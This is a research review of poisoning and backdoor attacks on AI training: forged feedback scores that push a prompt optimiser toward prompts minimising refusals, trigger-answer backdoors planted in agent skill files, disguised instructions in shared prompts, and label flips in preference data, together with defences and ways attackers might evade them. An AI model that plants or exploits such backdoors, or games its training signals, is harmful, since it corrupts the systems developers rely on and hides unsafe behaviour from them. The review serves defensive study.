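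However, the typical prompt may have been less harmful than these peaks suggest. Zhao and colleagues also report the mean harmfulness score during each run, which was 0.18 with TextGrad and 0.08 with Trace. The Trace mean was the same as the score before optimisation. In both runs the starting score equals the starting ASR, so the two measures seem to match closely. If they do, the ASR could have been near 0.53 in at most about one in six Trace steps, even if it was zero in all the others. For TextGrad the limit is one step in three. A developer who stopped Trace at a random step would therefore probably have ended up with a fairly safe prompt.

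The attacker in these two runs controls every score, which gives them far more power than poisoning 1% of a preference dataset would. As a defence, the paper suggests scoring answers with several independent measures and investigating large disagreements, but it leaves this for future work. The idea is promising because, in the worked example of λ, a safety score would disagree sharply with a corrupted helpfulness score. The defence would fail if all the measures came from the same compromised supplier.

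### Forging a score without access to the scorer

For the fake feedback attack, the team restored the genuine helpfulness score, and the attacker could only write queries. The attacker ended each query with a forged score, which was 10 for requests likely to draw a harmful answer and 0 for low-risk ones. ΔASR rose from −0.02 to 0.23, and the prompt at the peak told the assistant to fulfil requests directly and minimise refusals.

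A fake high score helps the attacker only when it appears beside a harmful answer, because beside a refusal it makes refusing look successful. Before optimisation, the assistant answered only about 7% of the test requests harmfully, so a batch of ten would contain at least one harmful answer only about half the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 0.52). The attacker must therefore predict which requests will work. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker can learn this by sending requests to the public assistant and keeping those that succeed, which takes time but no special access. The attack may also get easier as it proceeds. Once the prompt discourages refusals, more of the fake tens appear beside harmful answers, which strengthens the false link between harmful answers and high scores.

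The experiment doesn't show exactly how the forged number causes the damage. The number is part of the query, so it is in the assistant's input and may also be in the reward model's. Either model could respond to it even if the optimiser ignored it. Repeating the experiment with the numbers shuffled among the queries would help to separate these effects. If the optimiser is following the numbers, shuffling them should remove most of the damage.

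It's also unclear how much the size of the forged number mattered, because the experiment used only 10 and 0. The real helpfulness scores averaged between 0.54 and 0.61. If the optimiser saw them on that scale, a forged 10 was more than 16 times as high as a typical real score, which might make it more persuasive or more suspicious. A simple program could reject queries that contain a labelled number outside the normal range, but an attacker could respond by forging a 0.9.

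### Fake feedback with a weaker score

When the team combined fake feedback with the correctness score, ΔASR reached 0.48. They call this "a strong compounding effect" and the attack a catalyst, but the figures fit a simpler account in which the two effects add up. Fake feedback raised ΔASR by 0.25 with the helpfulness score (from −0.02 to 0.23), and switching to correctness raised it by 0.20 without fake feedback (from −0.02 to 0.18). Adding both increases to −0.02 gives 0.43, not far below 0.48.

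The paper also points out that the highest ASR in this run, 56%, exceeds the 54% from direct control of the score, though a two-point gap is too small to be meaningful on 300 test requests. Strikingly, when the developer had picked a score that gave no protection, an outsider who could only write queries reached about the same ASR as an attacker who controlled every score.

### A warning sign that fades

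Fake feedback slightly lowered the genuine score. The mean helpfulness score was 0.57 during the attack and 0.61 in the run without it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers could watch for such a decline, but the score started at 0.55, so a developer who watched only the attacked run would have seen a small improvement. The developer would need a clean run for comparison to notice the loss.

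The sign is weaker still in the other two fake feedback runs without a defence. With the correctness score, the mean was 0.54 during the attack and 0.55 without it, although this attack did the most damage. When only 10% of the queries were harmful, the mean helpfulness score rose by 0.06, the same as in the run without fake feedback.

### When most queries are harmless

That 10% run comes closest to real use. The researchers took 90% of the queries from WildGuardMix, a dataset of mostly harmless requests, and 10% from HarmBench. ΔASR was 0.10. With one harmful query in ten, about a third of ten-query batches would contain none (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35), so the optimiser would get regular chances to undo the damage.

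The paper compares this 0.10 with the −0.02 from the run that had only harmful queries and no fake feedback. Those runs differed in both the forged scores and the mixture of queries, so the comparison doesn't show how much the forged scores contributed. Batches full of harmful requests led the optimiser to write a strict safety instruction straight away. A batch with nine harmless requests might not, and an optimiser that tries to be more helpful to ordinary users could loosen the prompt without any attack. The missing control is a run with the same 90/10 mixture and no forged scores. If that run gave a ΔASR of 0.08, the forged scores would have added only 0.02.

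The paper's name for this condition, "10% poison data", may also be misleading. In the main attack, low-risk requests carry a forged 0, and the description of the 10% run doesn't specify whether the harmless queries did too. If they did, the attacker had altered every query, and the poisoning rate was 100%.

### How much of this could be chance?

An ASR of 7% on 300 requests has a standard error of

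√(0.07 × 0.93 / 300) ≈ 0.015.

ΔASR is inflated because it uses the highest of 50 readings. If the readings were independent, the highest would be on average a little over two standard errors above the true value, so an assistant whose safety never changed would show a ΔASR of about 0.03. The actual inflation is probably smaller, because the readings all use the same 300 requests and so are not independent. It is far too small to explain the increases of 0.23 and 0.48. The increases of 0.07 and 0.10 also exceed it, but by much less.

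Variation between whole runs is a bigger concern. If the optimiser makes an unusual guess at step five, it writes a different prompt, which changes the answers and guesses that follow. The team had GPT-4.1 always choose its most probable next word, which makes runs easier to reproduce, but a different order of queries could still lead the optimiser to write different prompts. The preprint gives one figure for each condition and no margins of error.

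In *Does DSPy prompt optimization weaken adversarial robustness?* (2026), Imran Ahamed, a co-founder of a security company, ranked three prompt optimisers by how well the resulting assistants resisted prompt injection. After two more runs with different random seeds, the optimiser that had ranked first came last and the other two tied. The test had only five user tasks, so it was much noisier than one with 300 requests, but variation between seeds is a problem for any single run.

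Because optimisation is erratic, Zhao and colleagues added a second measure, the share of steps at which the ASR rose. For the fake feedback attack, this measure doesn't support the first. The ASR rose at 44% of steps during the attack, compared with 49% in the harmless run with the helpfulness score. The two measures can disagree because a few large jumps can outweigh many small declines. The peak of 30% may therefore have depended on a few lucky rewrites, and repeated runs would show how often these occur.

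All nine runs used the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. A different model might be better at telling a user's text from a real score, or more willing to write a permissive prompt, so the exact increases may not apply to current systems. The basic weakness doesn't depend on the model, since any optimiser that receives scores and untrusted text in one stream has to tell them apart.

### Marking the boundaries of a query

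The highlighting defence puts each query between an opening and a closing tag before the optimiser reads it. A forged score then appears inside the tags, while the real score appears outside them. With this change, ΔASR fell from 0.23 to 0.07 and the highest ASR from 30% to 15%.

The description implies that the tags appear only in the optimiser's input. If so, the assistant and the reward model still receive the forged scores as before, and the large fall suggests that most of the damage came from the optimiser confusing forged scores with real ones.

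Even with highlighting, the assistant was less safe than it was without the attack. The highest ASR was still three times the 5% in the run with harmful queries alone, although nobody had tried to get around the tags. Apparently, a number can still influence an optimiser when tags mark it as part of a query, as with the small weight w in the paprika example.

Zhao and colleagues call the defence "nearly a 'free lunch'" because the mean helpfulness score returned to 0.61 and the defence added only a few tokens. But the queries in this run were all harmful requests, so the score shows only that the reward model scored the answers to those well, and many of those answers were presumably refusals. It doesn't show whether the assistant remained useful for ordinary requests, such as help with a spreadsheet, or whether the new prompt made it refuse those too.

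The paper reports no test against an attacker who knows about the tags. Such an attacker could try to write the closing tag inside the query, so that the text after it seems to lie outside. Programmers have long defended web forms and databases against similar tricks. A program can remove or alter anything in a query that resembles a tag, or it can choose a new random tag for every batch, which the attacker would have to guess. Both measures take little effort and would make the boundary harder to fake, but they would not stop the optimiser from giving some weight to a number inside the tags.

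### Stronger ways to separate data from feedback

The highlighting defence resembles Spotlighting, an earlier defence against prompt injection that marks outside text so a model can distinguish that text from its instructions. Newer work tries to train the distinction into the model. *SecPO* (2026) uses adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. *SecOPD* (2026) trains a model on its own answers with guidance from a teacher, and is meant to resist attackers who adapt to the defence. But an optimiser is supposed to learn from scores, so a fake score might still mislead a model that has learned to ignore planted commands.

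Software that looks for injected text may not be enough either. When Liao and colleagues attacked prompts that several parties optimise together, four existing defences did not consistently restore normal performance, and in several cases they lowered accuracy. The attacker planted disguised instructions, which are harder to spot than a labelled number, so simple filters may work better against fake feedback.

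A more thorough solution is to keep the language model from making the final choice of prompt. Some prompt optimisers generate several candidate prompts and choose among them. An ordinary program could make that choice by testing every candidate on fresh queries and comparing the scores it reads directly from the reward model. Forged scores could still influence which prompts the optimiser proposes, but they could not affect the choice among them.

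Whether this would protect the assistant again depends on the score. In the helpfulness runs, the average genuine score was lower during the attack (0.57 against 0.61), so a program that compared candidates would tend to reject the unsafe prompts. In the correctness runs, the averages were almost equal (0.54 and 0.55), so the scores would have given the program little basis for choosing a safe prompt. A developer could also require every candidate to pass a safety test, using requests that customers never see. In the most damaging fake feedback run, harmful answers rose from 8% to 56%, and such a test would need only a few dozen requests to detect a rise that large.

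The developer can also review each new system prompt before using it. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* compared prompts from an optimiser called GEPA with models trained by reinforcement learning, in tasks where a model could earn a high score by cheating. The optimised prompts could describe the cheating more reliably than the trained models' written reasoning did. A reviewer would probably stop a prompt that told the assistant to ignore its safety protocols, but an instruction to minimise refusals might pass as good customer service, and a line recommending smoked paprika would look like ordinary cooking advice.

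## Can poisoned feedback be written into an agent's lasting instructions?

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet program. Before starting work, many agents read a file of advice, called a skill, which might explain how to check a formula or format an answer. People can write skills by hand, but several newer methods, surveyed in *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026), revise them automatically from records of past successes and failures. The model's weights stay the same, so everything the agent learns this way is in the file. A bad rule in the file can affect every later task until somebody removes it.

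### How SkillOpt trains a text file

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these methods, developed at Microsoft and three Chinese universities. The agent attempts a batch of training tasks with the current skill file, and a program scores each result, usually against a reference answer. An optimiser reads the successes and failures in small groups and proposes changes to the file. It then merges similar proposals, ranks them and keeps as many as an edit budget allows. By default, the budget starts at four edits per step and falls to two.

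The surviving edits go into a candidate file. The agent then attempts a separate set of validation tasks, and the candidate replaces the current file only if it scores strictly higher. After each pass through the training data, a slower update writes longer-term lessons into a part of the file that ordinary edits can't change.

A short skill can make a large difference. On a mathematics benchmark, a single accepted update raised GPT-5.5's score from 37.6% to 66.9%, and the final skill file was only 379 tokens long. Skills also work outside the program that produced them. One trained for spreadsheets in OpenAI's Codex raised the score in Anthropic's Claude Code from 22.1% to 81.8%. Companies therefore have good reason to share skills, and sharing one could spread a poisoned rule.

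### Poisoning the answer key

*When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on SkillOpt through its reference answers. The attacker supplies some of the tasks and answers, as a contributor to a public question set could, but can't edit the agent, the optimiser, the scoring program or the skill file.

Suppose the cooking company trains a skill on a public food quiz. The spice merchant adds questions that mention a picnic, all with "smoked paprika" as the reference answer. The assistant suggests dill for a potato salad, and the scoring program marks it wrong. After several such failures, the optimiser may infer that the answer to every picnic question is smoked paprika. The tags that weakened fake feedback tokens would not help here, because the merchant's answer is the real reference answer.

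Poisoned questions also influence the optimiser more than their number suggests. In the main test, Koh and colleagues poisoned 30% of 400 training questions, or about 12 in each batch of 40. The agent gets all 12 "wrong" at first. If it answers 70% of the other 28 correctly, it makes eight or nine genuine mistakes, so more than half of the failures in the batch come from poisoned questions. SkillOpt prioritises corrections of failures when it merges proposals.

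### From a pattern to a working rule

The attacker wants the skill to contain an exact rule that names the trigger, or a family of similar triggers, and the precise output to give. Koh and colleagues tracked this rule through each stage of SkillOpt. The table shows how many runs out of three reached each stage.

| Stage | What has to happen | Questions | Spreadsheets | Spreadsheets, altered optimiser |
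|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The optimiser notices the pattern | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Proposal | It writes an edit containing the exact rule | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Merging | The edit survives the merging of proposals | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ranking | The edit gets into the candidate file | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Validation | The candidate beats the current file | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Retention | The rule is still in the final file | 3 | 0 | 1 |
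| Activation | The agent obeys the rule on new tasks | 3 | 0 | 1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna was both the agent and the optimiser, and the questions came from SearchQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. The trigger was a code word placed before the question, and the attacker's answer was a fixed phrase that resembled the code word. In each of the three runs, the final skill made the agent give that phrase on all 200 test questions with the trigger and on none of the 200 without it.

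The poisoned skill was still useful for ordinary questions. In the only run that had a clean counterpart, the agent answered 169 of 200 questions correctly with the poisoned skill and 171 with the clean one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In a separate test, the agent scored 174 with the poisoned skill and 156 with the skill from before training.

Deleting the rule from the file stopped the behaviour completely and left accuracy at 174. A backdoor in model weights can't be removed by deleting a paragraph. The developer still has to find the rule, but the three poisoned files were only 629 to 1,562 words long. In Microsoft Research's blog post *SkillOpt* (2026), the system's developers describe skill files as readable and auditable. But a reviewer might miss a rule that looks like ordinary advice, as with an optimised system prompt.

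The wording of each rule affected how widely it applied. The researchers tried two similar code words that were not in the training data. One run's skill reacted to them once in 400 questions, another's every time, and the third's about 60% of the time. When the researchers moved each rule into the same otherwise clean file, it behaved much as before. None of the skills reacted to an unrelated code word.

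The attack was much less reliable with other wording. The researchers also tried three triggers with an unrelated answer, running each three times. Only one of the nine final files contained an exact rule, and the researchers report no test of whether the agent obeyed it. Most of the others mentioned the trigger but left out the attacker's answer. The three successes out of three therefore apply only to one favourable pairing of trigger and answer.

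### How the rule passes validation

Training references shape the rule because the optimiser reads the failures they create. It never reads the validation references, which only affect whether a candidate file replaces the current one.

Let v be the share of validation tasks that the attacker has poisoned, and Δ the candidate's change in accuracy on clean tasks. If the new rule gets every poisoned task "right" and the current file gets none, the validation score changes by

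(1 − v)Δ + v.

With v at 0.1, the candidate passes unless its accuracy on clean tasks falls by at least 11 percentage points.

Koh and colleagues saw this happen. In one run, they poisoned 10 of 100 training questions and 10 of 100 validation questions. The candidate file with the rule scored 77 on validation, from all 10 poisoned questions and 67 of the 90 clean ones. The current file scored 70. If it matched none of the poisoned references, it must have answered 70 clean questions correctly, three more than the candidate. The poisoned references would then have made the candidate look seven questions better when it was three questions worse at its real job.

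The rule also passed with 5 and 20 poisoned validation questions. With none, the optimiser wrote the exact rule several times, but no candidate containing it won. These results come from one run each, so they don't show how much each extra poisoned reference helps.

With clean validation, v is zero and the rule adds nothing to the score, but it still got into the file in all three main runs. One reason is that SkillOpt accepts or rejects a candidate as a whole, so a bad edit can be accepted along with a good one. To test this, the researchers chose 40 clean questions that the agent had answered inconsistently and tried each combination of edits ten times.

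| Edits added to the starting file | Average validation score | Times it passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 3 of 10 |
| Backdoor rule | 17.0% | 3 of 10 |
| Useful edit | 37.3% | 10 of 10 |
| Both | 37.8% | 10 of 10 |

The useful edit accounted for all of the improvement. In the first row, even the unchanged file sometimes beat the required score by luck. The choice of inconsistent questions exaggerates how often this happens, but SkillOpt made 40 updates in each main run, so the rule had many chances to benefit from luck or from a useful edit alongside it.

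In two of the three main runs, the slower update wrote the rule into the protected part of the file. That protection is meant to preserve useful lessons, but here it shielded the backdoor from later edits.

Koh and colleagues suggest validating each candidate again with one edit left out, but did not test this defence. In the carrier experiment, removing the backdoor rule lowered the score by only half a point, so a developer who kept only edits that clearly helped would have dropped the rule. The check would be much weaker if the validation references were also poisoned, because the rule would then appear to help.

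### Why the spreadsheet attack failed

In SpreadsheetBench, the agent edits a workbook by following written instructions. The attacker wanted it to write a particular phrase in a particular cell whenever a trigger appeared, while still completing the original task. After the researchers poisoned 20 of 80 training tasks, the agent never wrote the phrase in 120 triggered tests, 40 from each of three runs. They also poisoned 10 of the 40 validation tasks, and again no final file contained the exact rule. They didn't run the isolated activation test on those files, so the 0-out-of-120 result covers only poisoned training references.

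The first obstacle was that SkillOpt instructs its optimiser to write general advice and not to copy task-specific values, such as cell addresses and expected results. The attacker's rule consists almost entirely of such values. When the researchers sampled three of the 144 groups of records that contained poisoned tasks, the optimiser didn't write the exact rule for any of them, although the values were visible in all 144. The researchers then told it to preserve details that recurred across several workbooks, and it wrote the exact rule for all three.

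Abstraction does not always protect against poisoning, because it can preserve a harmful behaviour while dropping the limits on when that behaviour applies (*SkillPoison*, 2026).

The second obstacle was the edit budget. With the altered instruction, the optimiser proposed the exact rule at all eight update steps in two runs, but ranking removed it every time it survived merging. In the third run, the optimiser often had so few proposals that they all fitted within the budget, and the rule got through. Using that run's final skill, the agent wrote the phrase in 32 of 40 triggered workbooks and none of 40 clean ones. It also completed the original task in 21 of the triggered workbooks.

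To confirm that the budget was the obstacle, the researchers put a rejected edit back into one candidate, which then scored 70% on validation, compared with 45% for the current file. In another run, they raised the budget from two edits to three for a single step. The candidate passed, solving 24 of 40 validation tasks, compared with 18 for the current file.

Koh and colleagues rightly don't count any of these results as successful attacks. An attacker who can only contribute tasks and answers can't rewrite the optimiser's instructions or raise its budget. The new instruction also came close to asking for the rule, since it told the optimiser to preserve repeated triggers, cell addresses and expected values. The interventions show where the rule was blocked and what could happen beyond that point, but not how often an unaided attacker would get past it.

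Neither obstacle was designed as a defence. The budget protects the file only when there are enough competing edits, and a ban on specific values can also remove useful rules. The failed attack may also have made the agent worse at ordinary tasks. It completed 76 of 120 after poisoning and 88 with a clean skill, though that difference could be due to chance.

### Three runs and a high poisoning rate

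Three runs of each task are too few to conclude that question answering is vulnerable and spreadsheet work is safe. An attack that works in 60% of runs would fail three times in a row about 6% of the time, and one that works in 40% would succeed three times in a row equally often. The 200 test questions in each run don't make up for the small number of runs, because they all test the same skill file.

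The two settings differed in more than the type of task. SkillOpt had 40 updates in which to write and adopt the rule in question answering, but only eight in spreadsheet work. The slower update was also switched off for spreadsheets, so the failed attack was on a reduced version of SkillOpt. In Yang, Gong and colleagues' tests, removing that update and the optimiser's notes on past edits cut the spreadsheet score from 77.5% to 55.0%.

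A poisoning rate of 30% is far higher than in most preference attacks, although it may be realistic for a small dataset that accepts outside contributions. The researchers tried lower rates on question answering, with one run for each of 16 combinations of rate and dataset size. The exact rule was adopted in all eight runs at 20% or 30%, and in four of the eight at about 5% or 10%. At 10%, five poisoned questions out of 50 were enough in one run, but 20 out of 200 failed in another. Low rates can work, but the results are too erratic to give a threshold.

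In an early version of the spreadsheet tests, the agent seemed to obey the planted rule, but it had read the attacker's phrase in the experiment's own files. The effect disappeared once the researchers blocked access to those files.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, report higher success with a different attack. Their attacker contributes whole records of completed tasks, in which a harmful step appears to be the reason the task succeeded. When three of 30 records were poisoned, the step entered the skill file in 546 of 600 trials (91%) on a system called SkillClaw and 369 of 600 on another called Trace2Skill. But they measured only the text of the file, not what an agent did with it. In one of Koh and colleagues' spreadsheet runs, a similar attack left a generalised rule in the final file, but the agent never acted on it. Chen, Jiang and colleagues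 also switched off SkillClaw's optional quality checks for the main tests, so the 91% rate may not apply to a system that uses them.

### Cleaning a prompt that several parties write

In collaborative prompt optimisation, several organisations improve a shared prompt without showing one another their data. Each tunes its own copy and sends only the prompt's text to a central server, which merges the copies and returns the result for another round. In a study listed for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Liao and colleagues show that one dishonest participant can insert disguised instructions that survive merging and make the shared prompt less accurate for everyone.

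Ordinary detectors examine each submission separately, so they can miss a disguised instruction, which may look harmless by itself. The researchers proposed Anchored Purification Aggregation (APAgg), which compares the merged text with the original description of the task. The server first screens the submissions and replaces any suspicious one with the current shared prompt. It then merges the rest into a draft. A language model revises the current shared prompt, using the draft and the submissions as evidence. It keeps instructions that help with the original task and removes hidden aims or changes of direction.

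The main tests had three participants, one of them malicious, and covered three models on five sets of questions in mathematics, logic and medicine. Across the 15 combinations, accuracy averaged 66% without an attack, 43% under attack with no defence and 60% under attack with APAgg. Attention Tracker, one of four existing detectors tested, averaged 54%. APAgg improved accuracy in 14 of the 15 cases, though by only one point in one of them.

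The attack success rate is the share of questions that the model answered correctly with the original prompt but incorrectly after the attack. The APAgg defence lowered this rate in 12 cases and raised it in three. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the attack cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 45% to 21%, and APAgg raised it only to 22%.

APAgg was also weaker against an attacker who knew about it. When the researchers designed the disguised instructions to survive the cleaning step, GPT-4o's average accuracy with APAgg fell from 55% to 48%, still above the 41% without a defence. On the medical questions, accuracy fell from 72% to 49%, slightly below the 51% for the original attack with no defence.

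The cleaning step can also remove good advice. Under a different, much weaker attack, GPT-4o scored 49% on the competition problems without APAgg and 17% with it. Liao and colleagues suspect that the defence deleted useful instructions for writing proofs. A test with only honest participants would show how often this happens, but their published tables don't include one. In their abstract, they describe the attack as "far from fully resolved".

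## Which defences protect preference training?

Developers can't simply delete poison from a model's weights, so it is better to keep it out of the preference data, either while collecting labels or when cleaning the finished dataset, or to use a training method that limits its effect. Any of these defences can also damage unpoisoned data, and one is not worth using if it does more damage than the attack.

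### Making each person's labels count for less

The simplest precaution is a provenance record, which lists who wrote each prompt, who labelled it and which supplier or account it came through. If the developer later suspects somebody of poisoning the data, they can remove that person's work and retrain on the rest, although the record doesn't detect poison itself. Without records, the developer has to keep the poison or discard the whole dataset. After a break-in at a data supplier, for example, a record would let the developer set aside only the labels that had passed through that supplier.

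Records also let a developer limit how much one person can contribute. In the earlier calculation, an attacker on a system like Meta's needed about 720 forged hearts to make a neutral word look popular. If the company counted at most five hearts per account, the attacker would need about 144 accounts. The limit would discard some honest feedback from keen users, and it would not stop an attacker who can buy accounts in bulk.

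*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* deals with a related kind of flooding, where the data contains many near-copies of one answer. It shows that the standard way of fitting a reward model lets such copies shift the learned scores, and proposes giving an answer less weight the more it resembles others. An attacker who injected 500 rewordings of one planted answer would gain less under this scheme. But the guarantee depends on how similar the answers are, not on who supplied them, so it would not limit the influence of one person who flipped the labels on 500 unrelated pairs.

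A stronger measure is to have several people label each pair independently. Suppose a dishonest annotator writes prompts that contain a secret word, two honest annotators label the same pairs, and the developer keeps the majority label. If each honest annotator picks the safe answer 90% of the time, the harmful answer wins only when at least one of those two picks it, which happens for 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the pairs. In the earlier example with two adjustable numbers, the safe answer would then lead by 1.45 points on triggered requests instead of trailing by 1.39.

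Real annotators disagree more than that. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. If they all err equally often, each is right about 84% of the time, and the attacker would win 30% of the triggered pairs, still well short of half.

The protection depends on annotators working independently. If 5% of them work together and the developer assigns pairs at random, about one in ten of the attacker's pairs will also go to an accomplice, and the two will outvote the honest person. If annotators can choose their own work, accomplices could choose the same pairs every time. Collecting three labels per pair instead of one also means that the same budget buys a third as many pairs.

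### A guarantee for repeated comparisons

Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, prove a guarantee for repeated labelling. They study online RLHF, in which the developer collects comparisons while the model is still learning. Whenever the model tries something new, the algorithm asks for m comparisons between the new behaviour and a fixed reference, then works out a reward from the share a that the new behaviour wins. The attacker can change at most C of the m results. The defender knows C but not which results are false, and raises the share to

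a + (1 − a) · C / (C + m)

before converting it into a reward. The correction is largest for behaviour with a low share, which the attacker may have marked down, so the model keeps exploring it. If m is large enough compared with C, the model very probably learns a nearly optimal policy. This holds for any attacker who stays within the limit, including one who knows the defence. When C is zero, the method is identical to the ordinary algorithm.

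The team tested the defence in a simple game on an 11-by-11 grid, without a language model. Moving right earned the highest reward, and the attacker tried to teach the player to move down by flipping comparisons that favoured any other move. Over 25 million moves, the player made the best move 97.72% of the time both with and without the attack.

This result shows protection only against a very small attack. With the paper's settings, its formulas give about eight trillion comparisons for each move in each square, of which the attacker could change about five million, or less than one in a million. Such a change would barely affect a simple average, and the researchers didn't run the undefended algorithm against this limited attack. The theorem doesn't guarantee protection against a larger share of false comparisons, because m has to grow in proportion to C. In this game it covers at most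 about one false comparison in 1.6 million, whereas the attacks on preference data corrupted between one in 200 and one in four.

### Why harmful text is a poor warning sign

Searching for harmful content is a poor way to find poisoned pairs in a safety dataset, which contains such content by design. In many of Anthropic's pairs, even the better answer is bad. A label flip changes none of the text, so a filter that checks only the text would treat the original and poisoned versions of a pair alike.

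A filter therefore has to check whether the label fits the text. It could score every pair with a reward model trained on trusted data and delete the pairs where the model's ranking differs from the label. The clean reward models in Rando and Tramèr's study ranked about 74% of pairs correctly. If an attacker had flipped 5% of 42,500 labels and the filter were also right 74% of the time, it would delete about 1,570 of the 2,125 flipped pairs, along with roughly 10,500 unflipped ones. The poisoning rate would fall from 5% to 1.8%.

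That is below the 5% at which the backdoor appeared after a single pass of PPO, but well above the 0.5% that badly damaged the reward model. The filter would also have removed a quarter of the honest data, including many of the hard cases that a reward model learns most from. An attacker who knew about the filter could get every flipped label past it by flipping only those that the trusted model already disputes.

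A developer without a trusted model can compare two untrusted ones. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), two reward models check each other's choice of training pairs. This raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 9.94 points when 40% of the labels were noisy. Random errors contain little pattern for both models to learn, so comparing the models can expose each one's mistakes. But the poisoned pairs that plant a trigger all share a pattern, so two models trained on the same poisoned data could both learn it and accept each other's poisoned pairs.

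### Cleaning data with a reward model's own features

*SAFER* uses a sparse autoencoder to choose labels to flip, and can use the same information to clean a dataset. The researchers trained reward models from two small Llama 3.2 models on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. They broke the models' internal activity into 16,384 features and looked for those that differed most between preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4o rated how closely these features related to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the highest rating.

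A pair gets a high score if its preferred answer activates the safe features more and the unsafe features less than its rejected answer does. The researchers poisoned the data by flipping the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, and cleaned it by removing the lowest-scoring pairs. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in the safety and chat parts of RewardBench that the retrained reward models ranked correctly.

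| Change to the data | Safety, 1B model | Chat, 1B model | Safety, 3B model | Chat, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Flip 0.5%, random | 93.2 | 91.9 | 94.7 | 90.2 |
| Flip 0.5%, SAFER | 83.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| Flip 5%, random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Flip 5%, SAFER | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |
| Remove 4%, random | 93.0 | 91.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| Remove 4%, SAFER | 94.2 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 90.9 |

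Flipping about 510 well-chosen labels lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy by nine points, while random flips at the same rate did no harm. Chat scores hardly moved even when SAFER flipped 5% of the labels, so a developer who checked only general quality would have missed the attack. The researchers tested only the reward model and didn't train a language model on its scores. Earlier experiments showed that much of the poison's effect can be lost at that stage.

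The gains from cleaning were much smaller than the losses from poisoning. Removing 4% of the pairs cut the smaller model's safety errors by about a quarter and the larger model's by nearly a third. But 4% was the best of five removal rates, and removing pairs at random moved the safety score by as much as one point, so part of the gain may be luck. Removing 4% did not lower chat scores, which suggests that the removed pairs contained little useful information.

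*SAFER* tests its cleaning method only on the original data, not on a deliberately poisoned dataset, so it gives no figure for the harm that would remain after an attack. Its scoring rule suggests that cleaning should work well as long as the poison hasn't distorted the features themselves. Flipping a label swaps the preferred and rejected answers, which turns a score of +5 into −5. The attack flips the highest-scoring pairs, so they would become the lowest-scoring ones and be removed first. An attacker who expected the cleaning could flip pairs with middling scores instead, which would do less damage per label but be harder to separate from honest mistakes.

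### Losses built for honest mistakes

A developer can also change the loss so that false labels have less effect, instead of deleting suspicious pairs. Most earlier methods treat false labels as accidents. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, for example, assumes that corrupt labels are rare outliers. Its method, R3M, in effect gives each pair its own correction δ to the gap between its scores, so that the model can fit a strange label without changing its general preferences. Each correction adds a penalty of λ|δ| to the loss, which keeps most of them at zero.

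This limits how strongly any one label can influence the model. In the soup example, with λ at 0.3, the honest label's slope stays at 0.27, while the flipped label's slope falls from 0.73 to at most 0.3.

Now apply the same rule to the ten pairs that contained the secret word, eight of which favoured the harmful answer. Among those pairs, the two honest labels are the outliers. With λ at 0.3, their combined pull cannot exceed 0.6, and the harmful answer's lead grows from 1.39 points to 2.51. A method that reduces the effect of rare mistakes can thus strengthen a backdoor, because poisoned labels are rare in the whole dataset but common wherever the trigger appears. (R3M's published abstract describes personal bias, ambiguity and lack of training as the causes of bad labels, not sabotage.)

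Noise-corrected DPO, from *Provably robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024), fails for a different reason. It assumes that every label has the same probability ε of being wrong, and it uses the loss

[(1 − ε) · loss(label as given) − ε · loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose a dataset has 700 pairs about fraud and 300 about weapons, and every honest label favours the safe answer. Somebody flips 300 labels, so ε is 0.3. The lead for safety in each topic is the number of labels that favour the safe answers minus the number that favour the harmful ones. At the start of training, when the model has no preference, the correction multiplies every lead by 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

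| Which labels were flipped | Lead on fraud | After correction | Lead on weapons | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of each topic, at random | 280 | 700 | 120 | 300 |
| All 300 labels about weapons | 700 | 1,750 | −300 | −750 |

Random flips shrink each lead to 40% of its true size, and the correction restores it exactly. When the attacker puts all the flips in one topic, the harmful answer gets a lead of 300 in that topic, and the correction enlarges that lead too. The developer used the correct value of ε in both cases, but the correction assumes that flips are unrelated to the content of the pairs, which is false in the second case.

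### Removing the most influential pairs

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) assume instead that the attacker chooses which labels to flip. The defender has the poisoned dataset and an upper limit K on the number of flipped labels, but has no clean data and does not know which labels were flipped.

The defence reuses the result behind the same team's geometric attack, which is that flipping a label in a log-linear policy shifts the gradient by β times the feature difference Δφ. The length of this shift,

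s = β‖Δφ‖,

is the same before and after a flip, so the defender can calculate it from poisoned data. The first method, Trim-K, deletes the K pairs with the largest s and trains on the others. If mᵢ is the lead, in points of reward, of the answer marked as better in pair i, the new loss is

(1 / (N − K)) · Σ −log σ(mᵢ), summed over the N − K pairs that remain.

Trim-K removes the pairs where a false label would matter most, without trying to identify which labels are false, so it also discards the honest labels among them. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but counts the most influential ones less. The researchers also tested both methods with a penalty on moving the weights far from their starting point.

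The guarantee limits how far the attacked gradient can be from the gradient of ordinary DPO on clean data. For Trim-K, the distance is at most

B + K · s* / (N − K),

where B is the change caused by losing honest data and s* is the largest s among the remaining pairs. If training also stays within a bounded region, the final weights stay within a fixed distance of the clean ones however long training runs. The proof covers every choice of up to K flips, so the attacker may know the defence in full. It applies only to log-linear policies, and it lapses if the attacker flips more than K labels.

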